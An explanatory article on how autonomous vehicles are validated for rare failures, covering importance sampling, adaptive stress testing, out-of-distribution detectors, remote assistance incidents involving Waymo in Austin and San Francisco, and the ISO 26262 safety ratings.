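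N ≈ 1 ÷ (p × ε²)

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a 10 per cent error takes 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million runs. These would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. If each run covers 10 seconds of driving, the engineers have to simulate 32 years of traffic, nearly all of it uneventful. They may have to repeat the work for the next software release.

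### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. If a situation x has probability f(x) in normal traffic and g(x) in the simulator, each crash in that situation gets a weight:

w(x) = f(x) ÷ g(x)

estimated crash probability = sum of the weights of all crashes ÷ number of runs

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in 1 normal run in 10,000, and that the car hits 1 in 100 of these pedestrians. The crash probability is then one in a million. Engineers now simulate 20,000 runs and make a pedestrian step out in half of them. The car hits about 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002:

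100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = 0.000001

This is the right answer, with the same 10 per cent error as before, from 5,000 times fewer runs.

The method works here because the engineers knew which situation was dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in 4 normal runs in a million because of low sun, with no pedestrian involved, so the true crash probability is 5 in a million. The 10,000 runs without a pedestrian have only a 4 per cent chance of including such a crash. The other 96 per cent of the time, the engineers report about one in a million, apparently accurate to within 10 per cent, when the true figure is five times higher. If a low-sun crash does turn up, its weight of 2 pushes the estimate to about 101 in a million, which is 20 times too high. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the estimates would average 5 in a million over many repeated studies, but engineers who run the study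 once will probably get an estimate that is far too low, and otherwise one that is far too high.

If the engineers had put a pedestrian in every run, they would never have seen the other kind of crash, however many runs they did. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid this problem by always drawing a fixed share of runs from normal conditions. This also keeps every run's weight to at most 2 if the share is a half, or 10 if it is a tenth.

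From this cap on the weights they derive an upper limit on the failure probability. One term in the limit allows for heavily weighted failures that the sample happened to miss. For N runs, a largest weight of W and a confidence of 1 − β, it is:

7 × ln(2/β) × W ÷ (3 × (N − 1))

In the pedestrian example, at 95 per cent confidence, this term alone is 0.00086, or 860 times the estimated crash probability. The same number of normal runs without a crash would give a tighter limit, 3.0 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00015. Importance sampling can therefore estimate the probability of a very rare failure well with far fewer runs than it needs to guarantee that the failure is that rare.

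One of the four researchers works for DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* proposes the method for autonomous vessels, drones and robots. A statistical model first estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and the tests then concentrate on the unsafe side. The experiments used a simulated car following another and a simulated quadrotor drone. In both, the targeted tests gave tighter limits than ordinary sampling, but neither experiment shows how well the method would work for a ship.

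Importance sampling also works less well when a scene has many variables, because the weights for the separate variables multiply. Suppose a simulated scene has 500 independent, normally distributed variables, and engineers shift each one towards danger by a tenth of its standard deviation. The weights then vary so much that 100,000 runs contain about as much information about normal traffic as 670 unweighted ones. If the shifts are a fifth of a standard deviation, the 100,000 runs contain less information than one unweighted run.

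### Finding a failure or measuring its probability

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Engineers can use a single failure to improve the software, but only estimating the probability gives them a rate to compare with human driving.

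Engineers use scenario catalogues mostly to find failures. They list situations such as a vehicle cutting in, vary the speeds and distances, and check whether the car passes each test. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) contrasts this approach with counting total mileage and cites CommonRoad, a public set of benchmark scenarios for motion planning. Scenarios can come from unusual moments in recorded driving or from experts' imagination. In *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) argue that developers need both.

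A catalogue is easy to understand and lets engineers run the same tests on each release, but it is hard to cover thoroughly. If each parameter of a cut-in scenario has 10 values, testing every combination takes 1,000 runs with 3 parameters and 10 billion with 10. High coverage also means only that the car has been tested on most of the catalogue. If it fails 2 of 1,000 cut-in tests, its failure rate on the road is not necessarily 0.2 per cent, because the two failed versions may be much rarer or more common in traffic than the rest.

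Recorded scenarios look more realistic than invented ones, but the other drivers in a recording were reacting to the car that was there, not the car under test. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the driver behind it should react, but in a simple replay that driver does not. To simulate the reaction, the simulator needs a model of how people drive, and the test is only as realistic as that model.

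### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. A search program controlled the random parts of a simulated encounter, mainly how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It scored each encounter in three ways:

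- It gained a reward if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
- If they did not, it lost points in proportion to the distance by which they missed.
- It lost points for improbable manoeuvres.

The program repeatedly returned to the most promising sequences and varied what happened next. Without the penalty for improbable manoeuvres, it could have produced near misses by making a pilot swerve at the last second, from which the developers would have learned little.

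The searches found a near miss in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. This rate measures how well the search works and is almost no help in estimating the danger in flight. In ordinary simulations with the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near miss in about 1 in 5,700 encounters.

With three aircraft, the program found near misses in 25 of 100 encounters. One of them showed a rare problem in how the aircraft coordinate. They do so in pairs, each sending the other a message about which way to go. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others fly around it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, so all three get the same instruction and keep converging at the same height. The developers already knew of this problem, but the search found it without using their knowledge.

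Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and searched for encounters in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near misses that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with its predecessor. The same method could compare two releases of driving software. It might have caught the Waymo release that made cars pass stopped school buses, if the simulator included school buses with flashing lights.

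In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. They compared the tree search that Lee and colleagues had used with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which disturbances lead to a likely crash. They report that the network needed less than 1 per cent as many simulation steps as the tree search. Their results support this for two of the three scenarios, but in the third the network needed 800,000 steps, 43 per cent of the tree search's 1.85 million. Both percentages are relative to the tree search, not to random testing.

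In two of the three scenarios the pedestrian was to blame, in one case for walking towards the car, so those crashes did not show how to improve the car's driving. The third exposed a real flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road and so had little time to react when one stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues had deliberately chosen a simple, unsafe driving model, and they did not test a physical car. The experiment shows that the search works, but not how many flaws it would find in a commercial ADS.

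### Rare-event simulation

O'Kelly and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability of failures as well as find examples. They ran their test on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles. They trained models of the other drivers on recordings of real traffic there. They defined danger as a low time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two vehicles would touch if they kept moving as they were.

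They used the cross-entropy method to learn which situations to simulate:

1. Simulate a batch of runs and rank them by danger.
2. Select the most dangerous, for example the worst 1 per cent.
3. Change the sampling distribution so that similar runs become more common, and repeat.
4. Simulate a final batch from the new distribution and weight the results.

The method learned to box the car in and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20 per cent. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling did with two experimental driving programs, one of which used camera images.

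The gain in precision was smaller in some cases. For one of the rarest events the researchers measured, 100,000 random runs gave an estimate of 20 in a million with a standard error of 14 in a million. The same number of weighted runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 9 in a million, but learning the distribution had taken another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Random sampling with all 600,000 runs would have reduced the standard error to about 6 in a million. The method is therefore more efficient than random sampling only if the events are rarer, the learning takes fewer runs, or engineers can reuse the distribution for later tests. O'Kelly and colleagues did find that much smaller batches gave similar results with the camera-based program.

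The problem of many variables arose in this study because each run had about 500, most of them settings of the network that imitated human drivers. To keep the weights stable, O'Kelly and colleagues allowed only small changes to these settings. This also kept the simulated drivers realistic, but it meant that the search could not explore very unusual driving.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), changed as little of the traffic as possible, so nearly all their simulated vehicles drive like the people in recorded data. At each moment, the program picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat to the car under test, and a neural network sets the probability that this vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in. The program weights each crash by the product of the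 ratios f ÷ g for every step of the run. Because most vehicles behave normally most of the time, most of these ratios are exactly 1 and the weights stay manageable.

The network would learn little from ordinary driving because of the curse of rarity, so Feng and colleagues trained it only on critical moments. For a two-lane highway, they discarded 99.78 per cent of the time steps. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, says this removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps events such as a driver running a red light.

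The table shows how many tests Feng and colleagues needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
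| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The evidence is best for the first row. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic and 3.15 million in trained traffic. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often per test in the trained traffic, but the two crash rates agreed after weighting. At the rate they report, the 234 million normal tests contained about 37 crashes. That is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate, but it leaves very few crashes of each type.

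The track results look more impressive but are harder to check. The figure for normal traffic must be a calculation, since nobody drove a real car through 25 million tests on the track. It was apparently calculated from the crash rate in the trained traffic, so it would leave out any kind of crash that the trained traffic failed to produce.

The method also depends on recognising critical moments correctly. Bai and colleagues, who include Feng, report that existing ways of doing this tend to be either too cautious or prone to missing dangerous events. If the program misses a danger, the traffic behaves normally at that moment, and the crash that could follow stays as rare in the tests as low-sun crashes were in the pedestrian example.

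### How well simulation matches the road

A simulated crash rate can be precise but wrong. If the simulator assumes that pedestrians step out from behind vans in 1 run in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the estimate of one crash in a million runs is five times too low, and more runs will not correct it. The 10 per cent error covers only chance variation within the simulator.

Errors in the simulated car's physics also matter. Dietrich and colleagues took starting conditions that are safe for a car that can brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that could brake at only 3 m/s². From 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the first car stops in 25 metres and the second in 67. A simulator that overestimates grip would record a safe stop in many situations that would end in a crash on a wet road.

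The behaviour of other people is harder to measure than braking. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their recordings of human traffic don't show how people respond to an automated car. Some drivers might keep their distance from a robotaxi, while others might cut in because they expect it to yield. Lee and colleagues found that their simulator overestimated how likely some sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were, because it left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft.

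Test tracks remove part of this uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tested a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source ADS, so the brakes, steering and onboard computer were real. The surrounding vehicles existed only in software. The car's cameras and lidar therefore had nothing to detect, and the tests could not show whether it would have missed a dark car at dusk. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they covered mainly moving vehicles and road layout, and they leave weather for later work. They compared their results with simulated normal traffic, not with the same car's crash record on public roads.

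Physical tests can also check individual simulated results, as Thatcham Research's crash-dummy test did for Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash. This is practical for a particular crash but impossible for millions of simulated runs.

Validity matters more when a simulator generates its own sensor data. In February 2026 Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road layout, or describe the conditions they want in words. The model produces lidar data as well as images, and can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo has used it to simulate tornadoes, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and an encounter with an elephant.

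This makes it much easier to build a test for something that no Waymo car has recorded, but it does not give engineers a failure rate. Importance sampling requires the probability of each situation in normal traffic, and a model can generate an elephant on a road without providing an estimate of how often that happens. The rarest scenes are also the hardest to check against real data. Engineers can replay thousands of ordinary stops at red lights and compare the simulated sensor data and braking with the originals, but they have few recordings of elephants. If the car handles the generated elephant badly, the fault could lie in the driving software or in an unrealistic lidar image, and if it handles it well, the generated animal may have been easier to detect than a real one.

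A convincing study would therefore use rare events that real cars have recorded but the simulator's developers have not seen. Outside researchers would simulate the conditions just before each event, run the same driving software, and compare its behaviour with what happened on the road. Agreement on ordinary drives alone would be weak evidence, because a simulator can be accurate for dry roads and orderly traffic but wrong in the situations that cause crashes.

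### Hazards that nobody put into the simulator

Everything in a simulator comes from its developers or their data, but hazards they never imagined can still emerge from interactions between the vehicles, rules and probabilities they supply. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, the conflict between three aircraft arose from coordination rules that work well for two, without anyone programming it. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, three vehicles surrounded the car and caused a crash through a combination of ordinary lane changes and acceleration.

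But a simulator can only produce interactions between things it contains. A simulator without loose objects will never produce a mattress on the road. Developers can also leave out whole phases of an event. O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator ends a run when the car hits something. This is reasonable for measuring crash rates, but no search in such a simulator could have found that the Cruise car would drive on and drag a pedestrian.

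Experts can fill some of these gaps before any car records the situation, but only if somebody notices them. Rahmani and colleagues give e-scooters as an example of something that was new on the road but not necessarily rare. A dataset from the year before they arrived would contain none, but an engineer who saw one in a shop could have added it to the simulator that week.

The best way to measure what a simulator lacks is to drive on real roads. Developers can log every situation they meet there that their simulator could not have produced, including harmless ones, and apply the Good-Turing estimate to the log. If 50 of 500 logged situations are of a kind that has appeared only once, about 10 per cent of future situations the simulator could not have produced, on similar roads, will be of a kind not yet logged. The developers won't know what those new situations will be or how dangerous,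 but they will know that their simulator's crash rate leaves them out.

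## Recognising an unfamiliar situation while driving

Cars will encounter some situations on the road that never appeared in a training set or a simulator. A car can still avoid harm if its software detects within a fraction of a second that something is unusual, and if it then has a safe response available.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class it knows a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

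probability of a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a network can classify objects only as pedestrians, cars or bicycles, and gives an object scores of 6, 2 and 1 respectively. The formula converts these scores into a 97.6 per cent probability that the object is a pedestrian. The detector could, for example, raise an alarm whenever the highest probability falls below 80 per cent.

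Softmax compares the known classes only with one another. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 also give 97.6 per cent, because the differences between them are the same. A kangaroo that looks only slightly like a pedestrian, but even less like a car or a bicycle, can therefore come out as a pedestrian with high confidence.

A network's confidence can rise as its inputs become less like its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains this for networks that replace negative values with zero between layers. Far enough from the training data in any direction, such a network reduces to a single linear formula, so the gap between the scores it gives two classes grows roughly in proportion to the distance. If there are only two classes, a gap of 2 means 88 per cent confidence. Ten times further out,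 the gap is about 20 and the confidence is above 99.9999 per cent.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a camera image can only be so far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this keeps a network's confidence from growing without limit. Even so, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark of road photographs, reports that networks tend to be overconfident about objects they were not trained on. Hein and colleagues reduced this problem by training networks to give low confidence far from the training data.

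Another kind of detector measures how far an input is from the training data. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, start with general-purpose vision networks that turn each small patch of an image into a list of numbers. A statistical model learns which lists are common in ordinary street scenes, separately for each of 19 classes such as road and car. For a new patch z, it adds up the probability density under every class y, weighted by how common the class is:

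p(z) = sum over y of p(z given y) × P(y)

A low p(z) means the patch is unlike anything in the training images. A second program groups patches into objects and averages their scores, so that one odd patch on a wall does not trigger an alarm. It also gives the lowest anomaly score to everything it recognises as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. This prevents false alarms from features such as a drawing on the road, but it could also make the system miss a hazard that looks like road, such as floodwater.

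Developers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar examples, but their answers can differ widely on unfamiliar ones. If five networks estimate the stopping distance at 24 to 26 metres, the road is probably familiar, whereas a range of 25 to 70 metres suggests that it is not. Using several networks multiplies the computation needed, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

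All these detectors have trouble when the objects are familiar and only their arrangement is new. In an image of a road worker holding a stop sign, for example, no single patch would look strange.

### What recent benchmarks show

Benchmarks usually set the alarm threshold so that a detector catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar input, then report how much ordinary input also triggers the alarm. The table gives results from *LARAD* (2026), *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The last uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny general photographs.

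| Detector | Test | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| LARAD | Street scenes with artificially inserted objects | 0.04% of pixels |
| UNO | Real photographs of unusual objects | 1.98% of pixels |
| LARAD | Real photographs of unusual objects | 2.51% of pixels |
| Query-guided polygons | Real photographs of unusual objects | 2.89% of pixels |
| ViM | CIFAR-10 | 31.65% of images |
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 | 63.81% of images |

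The road results look much better, but the rates are per pixel, not per image. In an image of 2 million pixels, 1.98 per cent is about 40,000 pixels, which might form one large false object or thousands of harmless specks. The set of real photographs also has only 100 images. By the zero-failure bound, even a detector that missed nothing in 100 images could still miss something in 3 per cent of similar ones.

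Results also vary with the type of hazard. LARAD relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to small, isolated obstacles. On a test full of them, it scored 78 out of 100 for average precision, compared with 94 for another detector, PixOOD. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) collected three-dimensional data from 52 real driving scenes, including some at night, in rain and in snow, and found that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current systems.

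An unfamiliar object may be harmless, like a plastic dinosaur in a front garden, while a child stepping out from behind a van is familiar and dangerous. Some researchers therefore try to predict the driving system's failures directly. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a monitor needs access to a network's internal calculations. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a planning network, a monitor that read the internal calculations scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. A monitor can therefore work well even if engineers cannot interpret the network's internal calculations.

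*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts collisions in simulated driving, with a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. At 30 mph a car covers about 37 metres in 2.8 seconds, and hard braking at 7 m/s² stops it in about 13 metres, so such a warning would be early enough. But the researchers measured the monitor's performance at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent of frames, which at 10 frames a second is one false alarm every two seconds on average.

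### One dangerous frame in a million

A low false-alarm rate can still produce almost nothing but false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of dangerous frames and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones, and that one frame in a million is dangerous. In 100 million frames, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous frames | 95 | 5 |
| 99,999,900 ordinary frames | 999,999 | 98,999,901 |

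Only 95 of 1,000,094 alarms are genuine, or about 1 in 10,500. At 10 frames a second, the car gets a false alarm every 10 seconds on average and meets a dangerous frame about every 28 hours. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a million.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a detector that had to flag five consecutive frames would be triggered by only one ordinary sequence in 10 billion, though it would catch only 77 per cent of dangerous sequences. Errors in successive frames are not independent, however, because a strange shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next four.

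Engineers can raise the threshold for flagging an input as unfamiliar, which reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous situations. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the best possible trade-off between these errors. Achieving it requires knowing how likely each input is among familiar inputs and among unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks supply samples of both, but no developer has a representative sample of situations that nobody has anticipated.

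The right threshold also depends on what the car does after an alarm. Easing off the accelerator causes little disruption, so a car can do it often. A request for human help is a much greater burden because a person has to respond. Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for more than 3,000 cars. If each car sent a request every 10 seconds, each agent would receive about 257 a minute.

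### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down helps even before the software has identified the problem. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so a car that slows from 30 mph to 20 needs 44 per cent of the distance to brake to a stop. On a freeway, though, a car that slows sharply for every shadow it cannot identify could be hit from behind.

Besides heading for a minimal risk condition, a car that cannot handle a situation can request guidance from a human, according to the best practice on remote assistance from AVSC (2023), an industry consortium. In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) said that if no help comes, its driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and Waymo said its cars keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over.

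Pulling over relies on the same perception and planning software that may have just proved inadequate. A car that cannot interpret the scene still has to find a clear stretch of kerb, and in San Francisco a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Stopping in a traffic lane is simpler for the software, but the car then becomes an obstacle. Waymo has built a tool that would let a remote agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

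### What remote assistants do

Operators describe their assistants as advisers. Waymo (2024) compared the service to phoning a friend. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, agents answer requests from a shared queue and do not watch particular cars. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and agents answer the average request within seconds. Waymo also writes that the car remains responsible for avoiding collisions, resolves most of its questions before an agent answers, and can reject the advice. In one video, a Waymo car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is approaching.

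About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and the rest, including everyone who handles collisions, work in the United States. Waymo removes an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. Aurora, May Mobility and Zoox also say that their assistants cannot drive the vehicles. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

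None of the seven companies that Markey questioned would disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not very informative because the car resolves most of them itself. That is a good reason to publish the number of answered requests too, but it does not justify withholding both figures.

Koopman rejects the idea that this advice is optional. He considers remote assistants essential to current robotaxis and says that their safety depends on four conditions:

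1. The car recognises when it needs help.
2. The assistant understands the scene, including relevant events before the request.
3. The assistant has enough time and control to resolve the problem.
4. The assistant does not make a mistake that the car cannot correct.

He considers the first largely unsolved, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases. He also accepts that assistants will sometimes make mistakes, so the fourth condition requires training and monitoring that keep dangerous ones rare.

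### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children on the other side of a five-lane road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent this question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

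Four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car was stopped. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A human driver behind the car followed. Nobody was hurt.

Koopman's first condition held, because the car stopped and asked for help. There also seems to have been enough time, since the stationary car could have waited until the bus folded in its stop arms. The fourth condition failed. The second may have failed too, but the NTSB has not said what the agent could see or why they answered "No". The wording of the car's question may have contributed, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could apply to either.

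Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this error. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and a delay that short is unlikely to cause such an error when the car is standing still and the stop arms stay out.

The case also shows that the car has limited ability to reject advice. If an agent suggests a path into a cyclist, the car's sensors provide independent evidence against it. In Austin, the car requested help because its own evidence had not settled the question, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that requests help to determine whether a traffic light is red. A second agent could check any answer that would send a car past a possible school bus, but two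 people looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

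The timeline combines a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's agents rise far above the usual number |
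| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing, but some cars evidently stopped more than once. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Waymo says the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. The city cannot check this because Waymo treats the detailed records as confidential.

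A queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than agents can handle them. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute, and after 10 minutes a new request has to wait more than four minutes, while the waiting cars block traffic.

Koopman's first condition held in a narrow sense, since the cars did request help. They may have done so too readily, because Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The third condition failed because agents could not answer in time. Nothing published suggests that the agents misunderstood intersections or gave wrong answers. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That distinction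 helps identify the cause, but the software's requests still created the demand that the staff could not meet.

Each car's decision to wait was cautious, but together the cars obstructed emergency services. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. The city's dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls without getting an effective response.

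Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This shortens the queue but removes a human check from some crossings, so safety there depends on how well the cars handle dark signals alone. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. That would limit requests from any cause, including unanticipated ones, as long as Zoox acts before the cars get stuck.

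Extra staff would not help if the mobile network failed too. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) includes staying safe during a communications blackout among its requirements. After a major earthquake, hundreds of cars could lose contact at once and pull over on the roads that ambulances and evacuees need. San Francisco wants operators to plan how to move their cars quickly in such an emergency, and to test those plans with the city beforehand.

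## What the engineering standards require for rare failures

Developers have to decide how a car should respond to a fault or an unfamiliar scene long before the car reaches the road. Many follow two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where a system can't handle a situation safely even though nothing has malfunctioned.

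ISO 26262 is not a law in the United States or the European Union, but manufacturers take it seriously because it can affect their liability, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018). In Germany, for example, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect by proving that it could not have avoided or noticed the problem with the technology of the time. The standard largely serves as the description of that technology.

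### How ISO 26262 rates a malfunction

Engineers first list the ways a system could malfunction. They then consider each malfunction in different driving situations and rate it on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequent). It describes how common the driving situation is, not how common the malfunction is.
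- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It describes whether the people involved could prevent the harm.

If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how strict the later work must be. The table combines Schildbach's sums with examples from *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) and hardware targets listed by the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020).

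| Sum | Level | Example of a malfunction | Dangerous hardware failures allowed per billion hours | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | D | Airbag inflates without a crash | 10 | At least 99% | At least 90% |
| 9 | C | – | 100 | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| 8 | B | Brake lights fail | 100 | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| 7 | A | Rear lights fail on both sides | – | – | – |

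A sum of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, means that ordinary quality management is enough.

A study done for NHTSA on lane-centring systems shows how much the driver affects the rating. If lane centring switches off without warning, the hazard is rated level B when an attentive driver can take over, but level D when the driver is distracted or the car drives itself. The analysts found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for driverless cars, so they assumed C3 for all of them.

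This assumption is reasonable, but it means that for a driverless car and a potentially fatal hazard, severity and controllability are both fixed at 3, and exposure alone determines the rating, from level A to level D. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes to make controllability informative again. Engineers would assess it through "transferability" and "predictability", using fault-injection tests and studies with human observers, and keep the rest of the rating table.

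### What the hardware limits mean

At level D, dangerous hardware failures may occur at most 10 times in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. At 30 mph, that is:

100,000,000 hours × 30 miles per hour = 3 billion miles per failure

The level D limit applies to each safety goal separately, such as "the car must not steer out of its lane unintentionally", and a car has several such goals. The limit looks strict next to human drivers' rate of about one death every 91 million miles, but it still allows many failures across a whole country. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 110 billion hours at 30 mph. If every car had one level D goal and its hardware only just met the limit, hardware failures would violate that goal about 1,100 times a year, and some of those failures would be fatal. Schildbach considers the limits too loose for automated vehicles, but adds that finished systems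 usually do far better than their targets.

The limit applies to the average failure rate over the system's operating life, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). A part may therefore fail more often as it ages if it fails rarely enough earlier to keep the average within the limit.

The two percentages describe how well the design handles faults. A single-point fault can cause a dangerous failure by itself. A latent fault, such as a dead backup computer that nobody has noticed, causes harm only when something else breaks. Suppose a computer has 500 faults per billion hours that could affect a safety goal. With 99 per cent coverage, 5 of them could still cause a dangerous failure directly, which is within the limit of 10. A more complex computer with 5,000 such faults would need 99.8 per cent coverage to meet the limit, because 99 per cent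 would leave 50 that could cause a dangerous failure directly. This matters for automated driving because it needs far more computing power than older car electronics.

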